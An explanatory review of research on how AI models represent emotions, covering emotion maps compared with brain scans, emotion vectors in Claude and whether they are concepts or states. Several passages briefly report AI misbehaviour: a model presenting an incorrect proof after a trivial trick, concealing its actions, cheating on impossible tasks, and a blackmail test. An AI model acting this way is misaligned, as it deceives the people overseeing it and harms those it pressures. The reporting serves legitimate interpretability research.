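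P = exp(x(i)·x(j)) / [exp(x(i)·x(j)) + exp(x(i)·x(k)) + exp(x(j)·x(k))].

Suppose each clip has only three numbers, which turn out to reflect adoration, amusement and fear. A kitten has (1.5, 0.5, 0), a laughing baby (1, 1, 0) and a man slipping on a cliff (0, 0.4, 2). The similarities are 2.0 for kitten and baby, 0.2 for kitten and cliff, and 0.4 for baby and cliff. The formula gives a 73% chance that the model picks the cliff, 15% for the kitten and 12% for the baby.

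The algorithm starts with random numbers that have no preset meaning. If the model picks the cliff, the algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make that choice more probable. A penalty on large totals pushes many numbers to zero, leaving each clip with only those that help predict choices. Du and colleagues stopped at 30 because adding more numbers hardly improved the predictions.

The 7.1 million trials cover only 0.41% of the possible triplets, but every pair of clips appears in at least three trials. When tested on choices not used to build it, the video model's map captured about 92% of the variance that any map could have explained, given the inconsistencies in the model's choices.

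### Categories and blends

Du and colleagues compared the maps with human ratings that Cowen and Keltner had collected on 34 emotion categories and 14 scales. Clips with the same leading emotion tended to lie together. When the researchers ranked 27 categories by how close each category's average position was to a clip, the clip's own category was in the top three for 72% of clips in the text model's map and 70% in the video model's. The maps also showed gradual transitions, for example from amusing clips to frightening ones.

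Many of the 30 components correspond to one emotion or two close ones. In the video model's map, one component correlates at 0.79 with ratings of craving, and others separate romance from sexual desire, which are combined in the text model's map. Du and colleagues classed 15 of the text model's components and 13 of the video model's as mixtures of categories and scales, which they take as support for semantic space theory.

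Judging by the correlations that the researchers list for each component, many of the mixtures are weakly supported. Nine of the text model's 15 have no correlation above 0.14 with any human rating, so they share at most 2% of their variance with any one rating. The video model's mixtures are better supported, and only three of the 13 have a top correlation below 0.2. Even a strong mixture is hard to interpret, because the ratings overlap. People who find a clip horrifying usually also rate it as unpleasant, so a component that only picked out horror would correlate with both ratings.

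### What the brain comparison tests

The brain data come from *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues, 2020), which scanned five people as they watched the clips. Du and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to check whether clips close together on a map also produce similar activity in small regions of the brain. The video model's map matched brain activity better than maps made from people's category ratings, their scale ratings or both. It had an advantage in the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other people's minds, but also in areas that process complex images and motion. The pattern was consistent across the five people. A second method, which predicted the activity at each point in the brain from the 30 numbers, showed the same tendency.

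Du and colleagues conclude that similarity judgements capture the brain's arrangement of emotions better than rating scales do. Their preprint could not test this directly because it contained no human similarity judgements. Instead, the researchers simulated them by comparing the ratings of three clips at a time and treating the clip left out of the pair with the highest cosine similarity as the odd one out. The map that best matched brain activity therefore differed from the human maps in two ways, because its judgements came from a model and were made by comparing clips.

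Noise in the human ratings could also explain part of the advantage. Only 9 to 17 people rated each clip, whereas each clip appeared in about 9,800 of the video model's trials. The raters were also not the people in the scanner, so the result doesn't show that a model predicts someone's brain activity better than that person's own report would.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in December 2026. The science reporter 赵 (2026), in *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?"), writes that the published version adds about 30,000 valid choices by 100 volunteers and compares them with the choices of 17 models. The human choices provide a direct check on the models' behaviour, which the preprint lacked. But there are only 0.4% as many of them as Qwen2-VL produced, which is probably too few for an equally detailed human map.

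According to 赵, the video model's map predicts activity in areas such as the temporoparietal junction as well as or better than human ratings do, a more cautious claim than the preprint's. The map still predicted brain activity after the researchers removed the effects of visual features, motion and general meaning. Without that control, a map could predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with emotion. The review *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* gives the example of joy that rises and falls with the brightness of a film. Even with the control, the activity may not reflect the emotion itself. Horikawa and colleagues point out that it could come from recognising that a landscape is likely to inspire awe.

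### Does seeing help?

The video model's map also matched brain activity better than the text model's. Du and colleagues attribute this to sensory grounding, the idea that concepts need a connection to perception. Size is an unlikely explanation, since the text model is ten times larger. But the two models come from different families and received different material. Qwen2-VL was given the clips that people watched in the scanner, while Llama was given written descriptions that leave out most of the colours, movements and expressions.

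The advantage may therefore come from what the model saw during the test rather than from what it learned in training. Llama's task was also noisier, because each trial used one of 20 descriptions of a clip, chosen at random. Researchers could measure how much the input matters by having one vision-language model make the choices twice, once from the clips and once from the descriptions. The result shows that a map made from video fits video viewers' brain activity better than a map made from descriptions does, but it is weak evidence that a model must learn from images to represent emotion as people do.

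A larger study, *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026), found that a model's ratings can substitute for human ones in brain research. In scans of 97 people who had watched film clips and looked at pictures, GPT-4's ratings identified much the same emotion-related brain areas as human ratings did. Because the human results served as the standard, the study cannot show that the model's ratings are better.

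### Matching clips without knowing which is which

Two maps can correlate well overall and still disagree about individual clips. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, tested for this by hiding the clips' identities. They had models rate how strongly each clip would evoke a long list of emotions, then computed the distance between every pair of clips, once from the models' ratings and once from people's. A method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport looks for the pairing of clips that best preserves these distances. If D and D′ are the two sets of distances and T(i,k) is how much of clip i the method assigns to clip k, it minimises

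Σ (D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² T(i,k) T(j,l), summed over all i, j, k and l.

Suppose clips of a puppy and a kitten are close together on both maps and equally far from a clip of a ghost. The method can match the ghost on one map to the ghost on the other. But swapping the puppy and the kitten changes no distance, so the method may match the puppy to the kitten, a different clip in the same category.

| Comparison | Clips | Correlation of distances | Same clip | Same category (of 10) |
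|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of people | 550 | 0.86 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
| People and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 550 | 0.56 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| People and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2,184 | 0.56 | 1.7% | 54.6% |
| People and GPT-4.1 | 2,184 | 0.49 | 0.8% | 45.8% |
| People and Molmo-7B-D | 1,973 | 0.23 | 0.3% | 20.3% |

With shuffled ratings, the method found the same clip about 1% of the time in the smaller set and 0.2% in the larger one, and the same category 16 to 19% of the time. Gemini and GPT-4.1 therefore reproduce the broad groups well but few of the finer relationships. Two groups of people also disagree about most clips, but they match on seven times as many as Gemini and people do. Newer models may do better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 date from early 2025 and Molmo-7B-D from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Molmo-7B-D saw only six still frames from each clip.

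On single clips, Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.37, compared with 0.31 between the two groups of people. But this comparison favours Gemini. Asanuma and colleagues compared it with the average of four raters per emotion, and each human group with an average of only two, and averages of more raters are less noisy.

Gemini did well on clips whose emotion is obvious from a single frame, such as those of kittens or blood, but badly on clips whose meaning depends on what happens. When a player offered a teammate a high-five and got no response, people mostly felt awkward, while Gemini predicted interest and admiration. When a person on a sled narrowly missed a car, people felt relief, while Gemini predicted amusement. Under appraisal theory, both errors would lie in how Gemini evaluated the event, since the images alone look cheerful.

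### Why these maps look categorical

In text models, the largest differences between emotion vectors usually follow valence, but Du and colleagues' maps are organised mainly by category. Part of this difference arises because a principal component can have negative values, so one large axis can run from unpleasant to pleasant. SPoSE allows no negative values, so it needs two components to cover the same range. The text model's map has such a pair, whose correlations with valence are 0.61 and −0.77. But SPoSE alone doesn't explain the categories, because when Du and colleagues applied it to people's ratings on the 14 scales, most of the resulting components followed the scales.

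The choice of clips also favours categories. Cowen and Keltner searched for videos to illustrate 34 emotions, so food, sex and baby animals each have their own group of clips. A model could separate craving from adoration by distinguishing food from baby animals. The choice of words has a similar effect in text. In NIBB's *Asking AI to Draw a "Map of Emotions"* (2026), GPT-4 arranged emotion words on a grid, three at a time. With six words, it put joy and surprise in one group and the four unpleasant emotions in another, as people did. Differences in arousal appeared only with 99 words.

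Results also depend on whether researchers compare emotions or individual clips. Suominen compared emotions, checking which of 48 ratings rise and fall together across a set of videos. The emotions fell mostly into a pleasant and an unpleasant group in both GPT-4's ratings and people's. This split looks much like the valence axis in text models, even though GPT-4's ratings are answers about videos, like the choices in Du and colleagues' study. Studies of emotion vectors also compare emotions, after averaging out the subject matter of individual stories.

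A representation of emotion can capture both categories and scales. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* describes a network that Kragel and colleagues built to distinguish 11 categories of emotion. Its output also predicted people's ratings of valence and arousal. Going from scales to categories loses more information. Horikawa and colleagues predicted emotion ratings from brain activity and used them to identify which of two clips a person had watched. They were right 81.9% of the time with category ratings and 68.7% with scale ratings. When they used only 14 categories, to match the 14 scales, they were still right 75.4% of the time.

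Finally, a model's choices show only the information it uses to answer the question. For a given clip, one to four of the 30 components in the video model's map were enough to predict the model's choices with at least 95% of the full map's accuracy. The activations behind those choices may contain much more information, but Du and colleagues did not examine them. They did change single components and generate edited videos to match, for example turning a peaceful campfire into a dangerous stunt. These edits link the components to visible content, but they don't show that Qwen2-VL uses the components internally, because a separate image generator made the edits.

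Even a model with one dominant valence axis could produce a categorical map. If half the clips are pleasant and half unpleasant, three random clips will include both kinds about three times in four, and valence alone can determine the odd one out. In the remaining quarter of trials, all three clips are pleasant or all three are unpleasant, so the choice depends on smaller differences, such as the one between adoration and craving. Millions of trials give SPoSE ample data to find those differences, even if they account for little of the variance in the model's activations.

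## Does an emotion direction stand for a concept or for a state?

A person can recognise fear in a story without being afraid. A language model's emotion direction for fear could likewise stand for the concept of fear, which the model applies to whoever it is reading or writing about, or it could be part of a state that changes how the model itself works. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 stand for concepts. They may well be right, but their argument from the variability of human brains supports this conclusion less than it seems to.

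According to Goldenberg and Gross, human emotions interpret a situation, by determining what counts as threatening or important, and reorganise a person's processing in response. In a frightened person, attention narrows, decisions speed up, memory favours threatening material and the body prepares to act. On this view, these changes are part of fear, not consequences of it, and they last longer than a reflex but fade once the danger has passed. None of this requires a body or conscious feeling. Goldenberg and Gross give the example of a group facing a shared threat. The group's collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up, although no single body contains its fear.

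Claude partly meets the first condition, because its emotion vectors respond to what an event means in context, much as appraisal theory describes. But Goldenberg and Gross find the vectors too uniform. They argue that the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and situations, so a consistent fear vector seems to them closer to a "learned semantic representation" than to the flexible way people's emotions arise. On the second condition, they think the vectors influence what Claude writes as any other feature of the context would, without reorganising anything.

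Sofroniew and colleagues also interpret their results as evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts, and they found no lasting emotional state. They use "functional emotion" for behaviour that these concepts drive, whereas Goldenberg and Gross reserve the term for something that does more. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends the looser usage in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* She points out that people say a laptop has memory without supposing that it experiences remembering. Goldenberg and Gross also define emotion by its functions, so the disagreement is about which functions count.

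### What an average can hide

Each of Claude's emotion vectors averages about 1,200 stories, and averaging can produce a consistent direction even when the stories have little in common. Suppose the activation for each frightened story is the sum of two parts. One is common to all the stories and has length 1. The other is peculiar to the story, has length 5 and points in a random direction. The cosine between two such stories is then 1/(1 + 25) on average, or about 0.04. In an average of N stories, the peculiar parts largely cancel and shrink to a length of about 5/√N, so the cosine between two separate averages is

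cos = 1 / (1 + 25/N).

With 1,200 stories in each average, this comes to 0.98. The two averages nearly coincide, although any two stories barely resemble each other.

Instances of fear can therefore vary a great deal even if the fear vector is consistent. Smaller models show such variation. Iyer and colleagues found that most pairs of Reddit comments with the same emotion label landed in different clusters, though differences in topic probably explain some of that. Goldenberg and Gross compare an average over many texts in Claude with variation between instances in people, and the contrast might shrink if they used the same kind of measure for both.

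### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists disagree about what consistent patterns in the brain mean. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) combined imaging studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness to test whether each emotion has its own brain region. Such a region would be active in every instance of the emotion (consistency) and in no instance of any other (specificity). No region was specific, because every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other.

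The amygdala, which many researchers had linked to fear, is one example. Its activity increased more consistently when people perceived fear in others than when they perceived other emotions. But when people felt fear themselves, the increase was no more consistent than chance would predict from activity elsewhere in the brain. Among the emotions people felt, amygdala activity increased most consistently with disgust.

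This result concerns regions, but an emotion could still have a pattern spread across many of them. Lindquist and colleagues note that some theories, including a version of Ekman's, don't tie an emotion to any one place. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* accepts that an anger "module" is unlikely but argues that anger may have a distributed signature, which a classifier could detect by reading many points of the brain. *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions* (2016) tested this approach by using short films or mental imagery to induce Ekman's six emotions in people in a scanner. The classifier identified the emotions accurately, and it generalised across people and between the two methods of inducing emotions.

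Constructionists accept that classifiers work but dispute what the result means. Barrett (2017), drawing on a paper with Clark-Polner and Johnson, says the pattern a classifier finds is a statistical summary, like the average American family, which has 3.14 members although no real family does. Barrett adds that different studies find different patterns for the same emotion, even when each study's classifier is accurate.

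For example, suppose a brain has six points, and each instance of fear activates one of the first three while each instance of anger activates one of the last three. The average pattern for fear is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). A classifier that compares each instance with the two averages never makes a mistake, even though no instance of fear looks like the average and two instances of fear may share no active point.

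Real brains may not be like this. The transfer from films to imagery suggests that the two kinds of fear overlap, but it doesn't show how much any two instances have in common. Better summaries don't settle the matter either. According to the review *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, a later meta-analysis used a multivariate method to produce a summary map for each emotion, and researchers have still interpreted its results as support for constructionism.

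The question of concept or state also applies to brain patterns. *More than labels*, a study of emotion words that Goldenberg and Gross cite, notes that the brain regions carrying information about emotion categories overlap with regions that process meaning. Another imaging study, *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions*, found no pattern for basic emotions that held across all three kinds of expression. It contrasts this result with two earlier studies, one of which had found such patterns, and attributes the difference to their instructions to label the perceived emotion. The most general patterns may therefore depend on naming an emotion. Similarly, in the models that Iyer and colleagues studied, clusters matched the emotion labels less well when the prompt no longer asked for an emotion.

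People seem to have general patterns for emotions as well as varied instances, and at least some of the general patterns may be conceptual. Uniformity fits a concept well, but Claude could still have the varied, flexible processing that Goldenberg and Gross look for, because an average would hide it.

A more direct approach is to measure the variation. *Nature of Emotion Categories* (Barrett, Khan and colleagues, 2018) recommends this for research on people, and it is much easier in a network. Researchers could record Claude's activations for hundreds of individual instances of fear, matched for topic and wording, and report how widely the activations vary around their average. Steering can't replace this measurement. In the six-point example, adding the average fear pattern would slightly activate all three fear points, which might well make the brain act afraid even though no natural instance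 of fear produces that pattern.

### More than the meaning of a word

If the vectors represent concepts, the model applies those concepts to situations, and they are not just the meanings of emotion words. Hollowell found that, in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a vector scored highest on its emotion word in only 6.1% of the documents that contained the word. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept, so some of the peaks are probably artefacts.

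The evidence from Claude is clearer. In the Tylenol test, the "terrified" vector distinguished the dangerous dose from the safe one only in later layers. The difference was largest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, so some of it may reflect the worried answer Claude was about to write.

Negation shows a similar pattern across layers. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements in which users said they were feeling an emotion with statements in which they said they were not. In early layers, the vector for that emotion was about equally active on the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activity had dropped almost to zero in the negated statements but remained high in the others.

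A third test kept the end of a message the same and changed one word near the beginning. The user says things have been really "good" or really "hard" in their ten-year marriage, then mentions a big anniversary party tomorrow. On the words about the party, the "happy" vector's activity in early layers differed little between the two versions. In late layers, the vector remained more active in the "good" version, and the gap was very clear just before Claude's reply.

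None of this shows that Claude is in an emotional state. A pharmacist who reads the Tylenol message would also conclude from the dose and the context that the situation is frightening, perhaps without feeling any fear.

### How long an emotion lasts

Even in the stories used to create them, Claude's emotion vectors were most active where the text expressed or implied the emotion, not throughout. They mostly don't persist the way sadness does when someone who has just received terrible news reads a cheerful sentence.

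Sofroniew and colleagues also tested which emotion the vectors track at each point in a conversation. They used eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who has had chest pains for weeks and is sure it's nothing. They scored the vectors at the end of the message, at the colon before the reply, and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. Scores in the reply correlated more strongly with scores at the colon (0.87) than with scores at the end of the message (0.59). The vectors therefore track the emotion most relevant to the next words, and Claude represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's.

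The researchers also used a probe for 15 emotions to look for a lasting state, a signal that stays active whatever a character is talking about. A preamble described each character's emotion, and the dialogue then expressed it to varying degrees.

| What the character does | Accuracy (guessing: 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
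| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Accuracy was lowest on the neutral topic, which is the closest case to a mood that persists in the background. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from the probe's failure on natural documents that a lasting state, if there is one, is probably not a simple direction. It could be nonlinear or implicit in what the model stores about earlier tokens.

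### Attention as a substitute for mood

The second possibility depends on how attention works. At each layer, the model computes a key k(i) and a value v(i) for every token i, and stores both. A later token t has a query q(t), and attention adds a weighted sum of the stored values to its activation. The weights are

w(t, i) = exp(q(t)·k(i)/√n) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(j)/√n), summed over all tokens j up to t,

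where n is the length of each key. A model could therefore carry no trace of a character's grief through a page about train times and retrieve it when the character speaks again. A brain needs continuing activity or chemistry to keep a mood going, but a model that can look up the past does not. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may for this reason be the wrong test for such models. They wrote this before Goldenberg and Gross published their critique, but it is a plausible reply to it.

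Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether stored information of this kind can influence a later choice. They had a model write 12 short passages about its experience in two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model then processed the same text again while the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant direction, but only on the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored keys and values could make a difference. The measure of preference was

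m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone).

Pleasant steering raised m, unpleasant steering lowered it, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random directions had much smaller effects that centred near zero. The result was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Berg and Kaiser also cite Sauers and colleagues, who found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces hundreds of tokens later.

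So models can store valence and act on it later, but what they store doesn't seem to be a record of how they felt. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it extended to the model's predictions about what a third person would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the valence as a property of the zone, which is more like remembering that a restaurant is unpleasant than leaving it in a bad mood. The measure could also miss a mood, because one that lowered the appeal of both zones equally would cancel out in m. Finally, researchers injected the valence in this experiment, and models may treat an emotion that arises in an ordinary conversation differently.

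### Does anything get reorganised?

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that emotion vectors reorganise processing because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. The number of layers is fixed, but the attention weights depend on queries and keys, which the model computes from its activations. Adding a fear vector could therefore, in principle, concentrate attention on threatening words. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing the weights with and without the vector.

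Decision speed can also vary in a model that reasons in writing before it acts. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, discusses steering experiments from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for negative emotions made the model deliberate more before acting. This looks like one of the changes that Goldenberg and Gross ask for, but vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism had the same effect, so it may have little to do with emotion.

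In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. Zare describes fear as "not a fixed vector" but a family of context-dependent states that combine displeasure, readiness, attention to threats and a tendency to withdraw or confront. Steering experiments show that emotion vectors affect what a model does, but Zare argues that these experiments have not yet shown the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that would make the vectors more than concepts that influence behavior. A convincing experiment would need to find several of these changes at once, in the combination expected for that emotion.

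### Emotions or situations?

The vectors might represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris proposes that models mainly represent the kind of situation an agent is in, including how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories would capture them. The "desperate" vector would then stand for something like "running out of options".

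Claude's stories could differ in their characters' circumstances as well as their emotions. The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, but the model that wrote them could choose the details. A desperate tenant with an eviction notice probably has nowhere to go, while a calm one may already have found another flat. If such a difference recurs in every topic, averaging over topics does not remove it.

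Peiris finds support in the Mythos Preview report. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a trait, yet steering with either made the model more careful, which would make sense if both suggest a risky situation. In another case, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris says satisfaction with a wrong proof would be odd if the vectors tracked functional emotions. This argument is weaker than the first, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

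To separate the two hypotheses, Peiris suggests applying emotion vectors and sparse-autoencoder features to the same episodes. Anthropic's report uses these features, which include "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion", to analyse cases where the model concealed its actions, but it gives no emotion scores for those cases. If the emotion vectors were flat while these features were active, monitoring emotions would miss the concealment. But the "desperate" vector could still represent desperation in other episodes, since concealment might involve no emotion. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. The order would not settle the question either, because according to appraisal theory, a person evaluates the situation before the emotion develops.

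A sharper test would vary emotion and situation independently in new stories. Two of the four combinations are informative:

| Story | Score if "desperate" follows emotion | Score if it follows the situation |
|---|---|---|
| A calm tenant who has nowhere to go | Low | High |
| A desperate tenant who knows another flat is available | High | Low |

The same stories could show which part of the vector affects behaviour. Researchers would first find a direction s, of length one, for having no options, by comparing stories in which the emotion is the same but the options differ. They could then split the "desperate" vector v into two parts:

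v = (v·s)s + r.

If v has length one and its cosine with s is 0.6, the remainder r has length 0.8. The researchers would scale both parts to the same length and steer with each separately. If s makes a model more likely to cheat on an impossible task and r does not, that supports the situation hypothesis. If r makes cheating more likely, lack of options can't be the whole explanation, though r might still contain some other feature of the situation.

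Steering with s could also cause later layers to represent desperation, so the researchers would have to repeat the test while removing r from those layers. Such removals need careful controls. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models, adjusting the removal to change the activations about as much as removing random directions did. The models' accuracy at telling positive tweets from negative ones fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than with the random directions. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were smaller and not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues caution that even the tweet result doesn't establish a specifically emotional mechanism, because the emotion directions also carry general information about sentiment.

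The two hypotheses may not be fully separable. "I have no way out" describes a situation, but in appraisal theory that judgment is also part of what makes someone desperate. If v depends on both the emotion and the available options, the model may have learned the connection between them that appraisal theory describes.

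## How does a model tell one person's feelings from another's?

When a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its last answer was completely unhelpful and a waste of time, Claude began its reply by thanking the user for being direct. The user was angry and the assistant was calm, so the model had to keep two emotions apart. Claude mostly does this by using one set of directions for the feelings of whoever is speaking and another for the feelings of the other person.

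The complaint is one of eight messages that Sofroniew and colleagues used to compare emotion scores at two points. Scores at the colon before the reply predicted the reply's tone better than scores at the end of the user's message (0.87 against 0.59), and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). For example, the "loving" vector was much more active at the colon for all eight messages, whatever the user's mood.

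These three correlations are only just compatible. If the message and the colon correlate at 0.11 and the colon and the reply at 0.87, the highest possible correlation between the message and the reply is

0.11 × 0.87 + √((1 − 0.11²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.59.

The first two scores together would have to predict the reply's tone almost perfectly to reach that limit. The figures more likely come from different selections of vectors, so their order is more informative than their exact values.

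### Present speaker and other speaker

If the vectors switch to the assistant's calm before the reply, Claude needs another way to represent the user's anger while it answers. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. They averaged the activations over each speaker's turns, grouped once by the human's emotion and once by the assistant's, which gave four sets of vectors.

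| Activations from | Grouped by the human's emotion | Grouped by the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Choosing the emotions at random is important because if angry users always talked to calm assistants, a vector for the user's anger would also be a vector for the assistant's calm.

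The two present-speaker sets were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker sets. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. The emotions were arranged in much the same way in both kinds of set, so emotions that were close in one were usually close in the other.

A small example shows why separate vectors for each speaker are useful. Suppose an activation has four numbers. For the present speaker, anger is (1, 0, 0, 0) and calm is (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). For the other speaker, anger is (0, 0, 1, 0) and calm is (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8). The cosine between anger and calm is −0.6 in both sets. When a calm assistant answers an angry user, the activation could be the sum of present-speaker calm and other-speaker anger, which is (−0.6, 0.8, 1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with each of those two vectors and −0.6 with present-speaker anger and other-speaker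 calm. With only one set of vectors, the sum would be (0.4, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.4 with both anger and calm, so it wouldn't show who is angry.

The vectors aren't specific to the user or the assistant. When Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got very similar vectors, even when the assistant narrated the dialogue as a story. They found no significant sign of representations specific to the assistant, though they can't rule them out. Following the user's anger through a conversation therefore requires the present-speaker vector during the user's turns and the other-speaker vector during the assistant's.

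The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other person. When the researchers steered Claude with the present-speaker vector for fear, it answered the greeting "Hi, Claude" by pleading for help. With the other-speaker vector for fear, it told the user "You're safe", and with the other-speaker vector for anger, it apologised. The present-speaker vector most similar to other-speaker anger was "sorry", with a cosine of 0.355. But that similarity accounts for only about 13% of the anger vector's squared length, so most of the vector must represent something else. Some steered replies also made little sense, such as when the other-speaker vector for surprise made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

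Across all the emotions, high arousal in the other speaker tended to go with low arousal in the present speaker (r = −0.47), while valence showed almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.07). The arousal pattern might help a model calm an agitated user, but it could also be an artifact of the dialogues. Claude may have written an angry user with an apologetic assistant more convincingly than an angry user with an amused assistant, even though the emotions were chosen at random.

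### People who aren't speaking

Users also describe the feelings of people outside the conversation. The user with the complaint might add that a colleague was delighted with the same answer, and later refer to the colleague as "she". Sofroniew and colleagues tested 16 such texts. Each described two people feeling different emotions, then mentioned both people again.

At the second mention of a person, the vector for that person's emotion had a low score in Claude's early layers and a higher one in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A word like "her" doesn't indicate an emotion, so the later layers must have retrieved the emotion from the earlier text, presumably through attention. Claude had therefore linked each emotion to the right person.

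The texts named both emotions outright, so they don't show whether Claude makes the same link when it has to infer a feeling. In the message about the unclear scan, for example, the husband says only that it's nothing, and a reader has to work out whether he is calm or just being reassuring. The researchers also only measured activity and did not change the link to see whether Claude would then write something different about the person.

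### Calm on the outside

The husband may be hiding his fear, and an assistant that answers an insult politely could look as if it were hiding anger. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for hidden emotions using dialogues whose introductions state what a character really feels. In one, Cameron is privately desperate after missing a third promotion but tells a colleague that the person chosen is a good fit for the job. They paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion and collected 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs. They calculated a vector for each hidden emotion the same way they had calculated the ordinary emotion vectors.

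The resulting vectors were very different from the ordinary emotion vectors. In other documents, the vector for hidden anger was most active where people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that might well have angered them. Its cosine similarity with the ordinary anger vector was very low, and it was more similar to the vectors for "docile" and "hurt". The researchers then removed almost everything the new vectors shared with the ordinary ones. The new vectors kept about 80% of their length and still promoted words for the hidden emotion.

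Steering showed the difference more clearly. In one scenario, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him, and a friend offers to help. Without steering, David said he was afraid. When the researchers added the vector for hidden fear, he said, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." When they subtracted the ordinary fear vector, he explained the threat and sounded glad that the friend had asked. The researchers concluded that the new vectors represent "emotion deflection", in which the situation implies an emotion that the speaker does not express.

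When users insulted Claude, for example by calling it useless, the anger-deflection vector was active during Claude's calm reply, while the ordinary anger vector was not. The deflection vector stayed inactive when users described injustice to other people, such as a neighbour beating his children, because Claude responded with open disapproval. The deflection vector's activity doesn't show that Claude is secretly angry when users insult it. The researchers would have expected hidden anger to affect how often Claude blackmailed someone in a test, but steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect. The deflection vectors also responded to some very positive messages, and the researchers could not explain why.

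### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported a direction that seems to distinguish the model from its users. They started with 200 sentences, each ending in "I feel:". Half described pain, including injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half were neutral or described non-painful things that share something with pain, such as fear, bad news or the feel of sunlight on skin. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the non-painful sentences from the average for the painful ones, then removed the main sources of variation among the non-painful sentences. The resulting direction separated painful sentences from the others in all 25 open models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters and included 11 base models.

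They then scored 420 short conversations at the point where the model was about to reply. In 220 of them, the user insulted, threatened or pressured the model, or gave it tedious work. In another 100, the user was suffering, and the remaining 100 were neutral. The table gives average scores in standard deviations from the mean of all 420.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User's suffering | Neutral |
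|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

In every model, harm aimed at the model scored higher for pain than the user's suffering did. The user's suffering scored slightly higher on the fear and negative emotion directions, but both directions responded strongly to both kinds of distress.

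Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a broken arm or a kidney stone, had the lowest pain scores. They averaged −1.43, well below casual chat. This may be partly because the researchers subtracted fear and negative emotion along with the other non-painful sentences when they built the direction, so a conversation that activates those two could get a lower pain score. But this subtraction can't explain why harm to the model scored above neutral, because that harm raised fear and negative emotion almost as much as users' physical pain did.

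Further tests suggest that the direction responds to more than harm. When users praised or comforted the model, the average pain score was −0.03, which is 0.46 below the score for harm aimed at the model and 0.57 above the score for the user's suffering. More than half of the difference between those two scores might therefore come from whether the user is talking about the model. Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell from 0.58 to 0.12, which was still 0.48 above neutral, so about half of the insults' effect came from their words and the rest from their target.

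### The assistant's pain or the next speaker's?

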